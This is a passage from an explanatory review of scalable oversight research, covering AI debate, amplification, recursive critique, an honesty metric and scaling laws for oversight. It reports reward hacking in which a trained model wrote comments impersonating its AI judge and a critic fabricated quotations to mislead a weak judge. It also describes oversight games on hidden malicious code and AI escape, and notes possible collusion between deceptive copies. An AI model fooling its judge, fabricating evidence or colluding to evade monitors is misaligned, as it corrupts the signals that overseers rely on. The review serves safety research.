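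A single opening critique produced all of the benefit, and further rounds changed hardly any verdicts, so the method is inexpensive to run. The result therefore owed almost nothing to debate's deeper theoretical advantage, which is the ability to narrow a dispute to a point the judge can settle. The critics also had no incentive to mislead anyone, because they were free to agree with a good solution and earned nothing for winning, but training can create such an incentive.

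### What happens when critics learn to win?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed fixed during training. The model being trained solved each problem as Alice, then criticised the solution as Bob. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

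Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge by writing comments in its solutions as though it were the judge. About 90% of its solutions had such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With Bob, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate thus recovered

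$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of what the weaker reward had cost. The stability matters more than these two points. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depends on a limit on how much Bob could write. In early trials without one, Bob learned to write at length and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. The researchers capped his critiques at between 50 and 150 words, and they expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge without some such limit. The cap also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The researchers had told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he earned points only when the judge ruled against Alice, so he learned to object nearly every time.

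Results were worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored much of her lost accuracy. So more rounds may help in training with a weak judge, although they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

Another of their experiments suggests that it is hard to help an unskilled judge. They reversed Bob's incentive, rewarding him whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. The same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, so it could tell which solutions were right but had trouble convincing the judge.

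A method that takes less compute gave similar results on critics. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems and Lean proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic reduced the loss. Selecting the most effective critiques was not clearly better than using ordinary ones. A reply from the solver helped on programs and puzzles but did harm on Lean proofs. The main tests covered only 28 questions.

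Earlier work on reading questions measured the judge's accuracy instead of the trained model's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points after debate training. The mathematics result is more direct evidence that debate can work as a training method, because the trained model's own answers improved. But mathematics has definite answers, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive nonsense harder to recognise on subjective questions.

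### The evidence on amplification

Experiments on amplification are fewer and mostly simpler. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested it on five small algorithmic problems, with a program standing in for the person. The model learned to solve the problems about as well as one trained on the correct answers, with at most moderately more training. This shows that a model can build up from easy questions to hard ones without being given correct answers to the hard ones. But the problems split cleanly into smaller ones and the program never made a bad judgement, so the experiments did not test what people find difficult.

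OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) studied a fuzzier task. A model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could give feedback on each summary without reading the rest of the book. The summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. Many read like lists of events, possibly because the parts were accurate but nobody could see how they fit together.

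In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer. 32 annotators answered exam questions. Others then compared two of these answers and gave their own, and different annotators compared two of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the original answers to 82.5% after the first round of comparison and 90.6% after the second.

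Some of this gain comes from using more people. A second-level critique takes about as much work as five separate answers, and a majority vote of five answers was right 81.8% of the time. The critiques beat that vote by about 9 points. On civil service questions the advantage was only 2 points, or between one and two of the 64 questions.

The researchers then gave annotators questions too hard for most of them, along with answers and critiques from a Qwen model with either 7 or 72 billion parameters.

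| Questions and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person sees answers | Person also sees critiques | Person also sees critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

People with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone, so they were doing more than deferring to it. But the third level of critique lowered accuracy each time. Each drop was between one and three questions and could be chance, but the results don't support the hope that each further level makes judgement easier. Models were also poor at criticising critiques.

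Decomposition also did little in Shi and colleagues' safety experiment, where splitting tasks into parts for people hardly changed their overall accuracy.

### Does honesty earn more than deception?

Most of these studies measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to train honest systems. Suppose a judge believes whatever an AI system tells it. Current models mostly give true answers to simple questions, so the judge will mostly be right. But the system would get the same reward for lying, so training on the judge's verdicts would not help keep it honest.

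They propose measuring the agent score difference instead:

$$\text{ASD}=\ln p_{\top}-\ln p_{\bot}$$

Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that. The two needn't add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. The difference is positive if the system scores higher when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one.

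The table compares four judges. In the second column, the system chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time. In the third, researchers assign it a side at random, as in most consultancy experiments.

| Judge | Accuracy, system chooses | Accuracy, random side | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes whatever it hears | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Gives true claims 0.8 and false claims 0.6 | 90% | 50% | 0.29 |
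| Gives true claims 0.8 and false claims 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 1.39 |
| Stays at 0.5 and guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the first two judges, although only the second rewards honesty. The first judge's accuracy depends entirely on how often the system happens to be truthful. The new measure also fails to distinguish a judge who believes everything from one who refuses to take a side. It gives both zero, although the one who refuses is much safer under the fallback rule.

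The same point explains why debate so often beats consultancy. A judge that hears only one side, which is wrong half the time, will do badly if it trusts what it hears. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that the AI judge in one earlier study sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Researchers later trained a better calibrated judge, and debate still did better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the consultant choose its side. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When one side in a debate could choose, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a right choice than in consultancy, but much better at rejecting a wrong one.

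Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure, agent score difference, on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored highest. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, perhaps because a judge that questions a consultant is easier to manipulate. The ranking is tentative because the problems were easy and the models lied on instruction. Still, the measure allows a fairer comparison between methods than accuracy does.

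### What happens as the gap grows?

A method that works when the AI system is slightly better than the judge may fail when it is much better. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If an overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system it oversees has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

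$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

When two sides' ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker side wins one game in eleven. Each model in the study has a general rating, from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for how well it oversees and evades oversight in a particular game. A 400-point gap in general ratings can therefore correspond to a much smaller gap in the game ratings.

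In debates on questions about common misconceptions, judges with more general ability had higher ratings, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. On one set of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference to either the judge's or the debater's rating. In a game where one model hid a malicious change in a program and another looked for it, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were no better at hiding their changes, but they were more likely to write ones that worked.

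Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if people oversaw a strong system through a chain, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one and then becomes the next overseer. Every link has to hold. Four links that each hold 85% of the time will all hold only 52% of the time. With the best number of links for a general gap of 400 points, they estimate these chances of success:

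| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the Mafia member in a group | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a war game | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. Debate is clearly the best of the four, but roughly even odds are too low to justify releasing a dangerous system. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two copies of a deceptive system might cooperate.

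### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reject a bad redesign for the wrong reason. Suppose a redesign charges some customers twice, but the judge rejects it because the critic complains about confusing variable names. An experiment would count that verdict as correct, but training on such verdicts would teach the model to choose better names without fixing the double charges.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected right and wrong solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong with each flawed one. For the programming problems, they also collected arguments about whether a program was correct and asked models to assess them. The best models could nearly always tell whether an argument had reached the right verdict. They were much worse at explaining what was wrong with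 an argument that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. The best model found the real problem in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%.

The experts often disagreed, so some of those failures may be different but reasonable descriptions of the same argument. An AI grader also decided whether two descriptions matched. Still, the gap is large enough that researchers should record why a judge rejected an answer as well as whether the rejection was right. Most debate experiments don't record the reason, and those in which judges only pick between two answers could be rewarding critics who merely sounded severe as well as those who found the real mistake.

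### The results side by side

None of these studies ran amplification and debate on the same questions with the same judges, so they cannot show which is better. Most also required a verdict on every question, so the last column has the least evidence, although it matters most for work that nobody can judge.

| Method | Task | Gap between judge and AI | Result | When the judge was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
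| Debate with human judges (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) | Statements about unfamiliar science | People without the relevant expertise | Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% | Had to choose, but low confidence was a warning of mistakes |
| Debate about a hidden text (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) | Reading questions | Judge could not see the text | Better than judging alone, no better than reading the text | Had to choose |
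| Debate with a shared text or problem (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) | Mathematics, logic and others | Weaker model as judge | Little or no gain over judging alone | Had to choose |
| Proposer and critic (Elasky and colleagues) | Programs and puzzles | Weaker model as judge | Clear gains in three of five pairs | Had to choose; in the other two pairs, judges checked less once a critic had spoken |
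| Debate training (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues) | Competition mathematics | Smaller, fixed model as judge | Peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic | Split votes gave both sides partial reward |
| Amplification (Christiano and colleagues) | Algorithmic problems | Program could only split problems and combine answers | About as accurate as training on correct answers | Returned a question mark if the answers it received were inconsistent |
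| Recursive critique (Wen, Lou and colleagues) | Hard exam questions | People weaker than the model | Up to 70.3% in mathematics, against 43.8% alone | Had to answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 |
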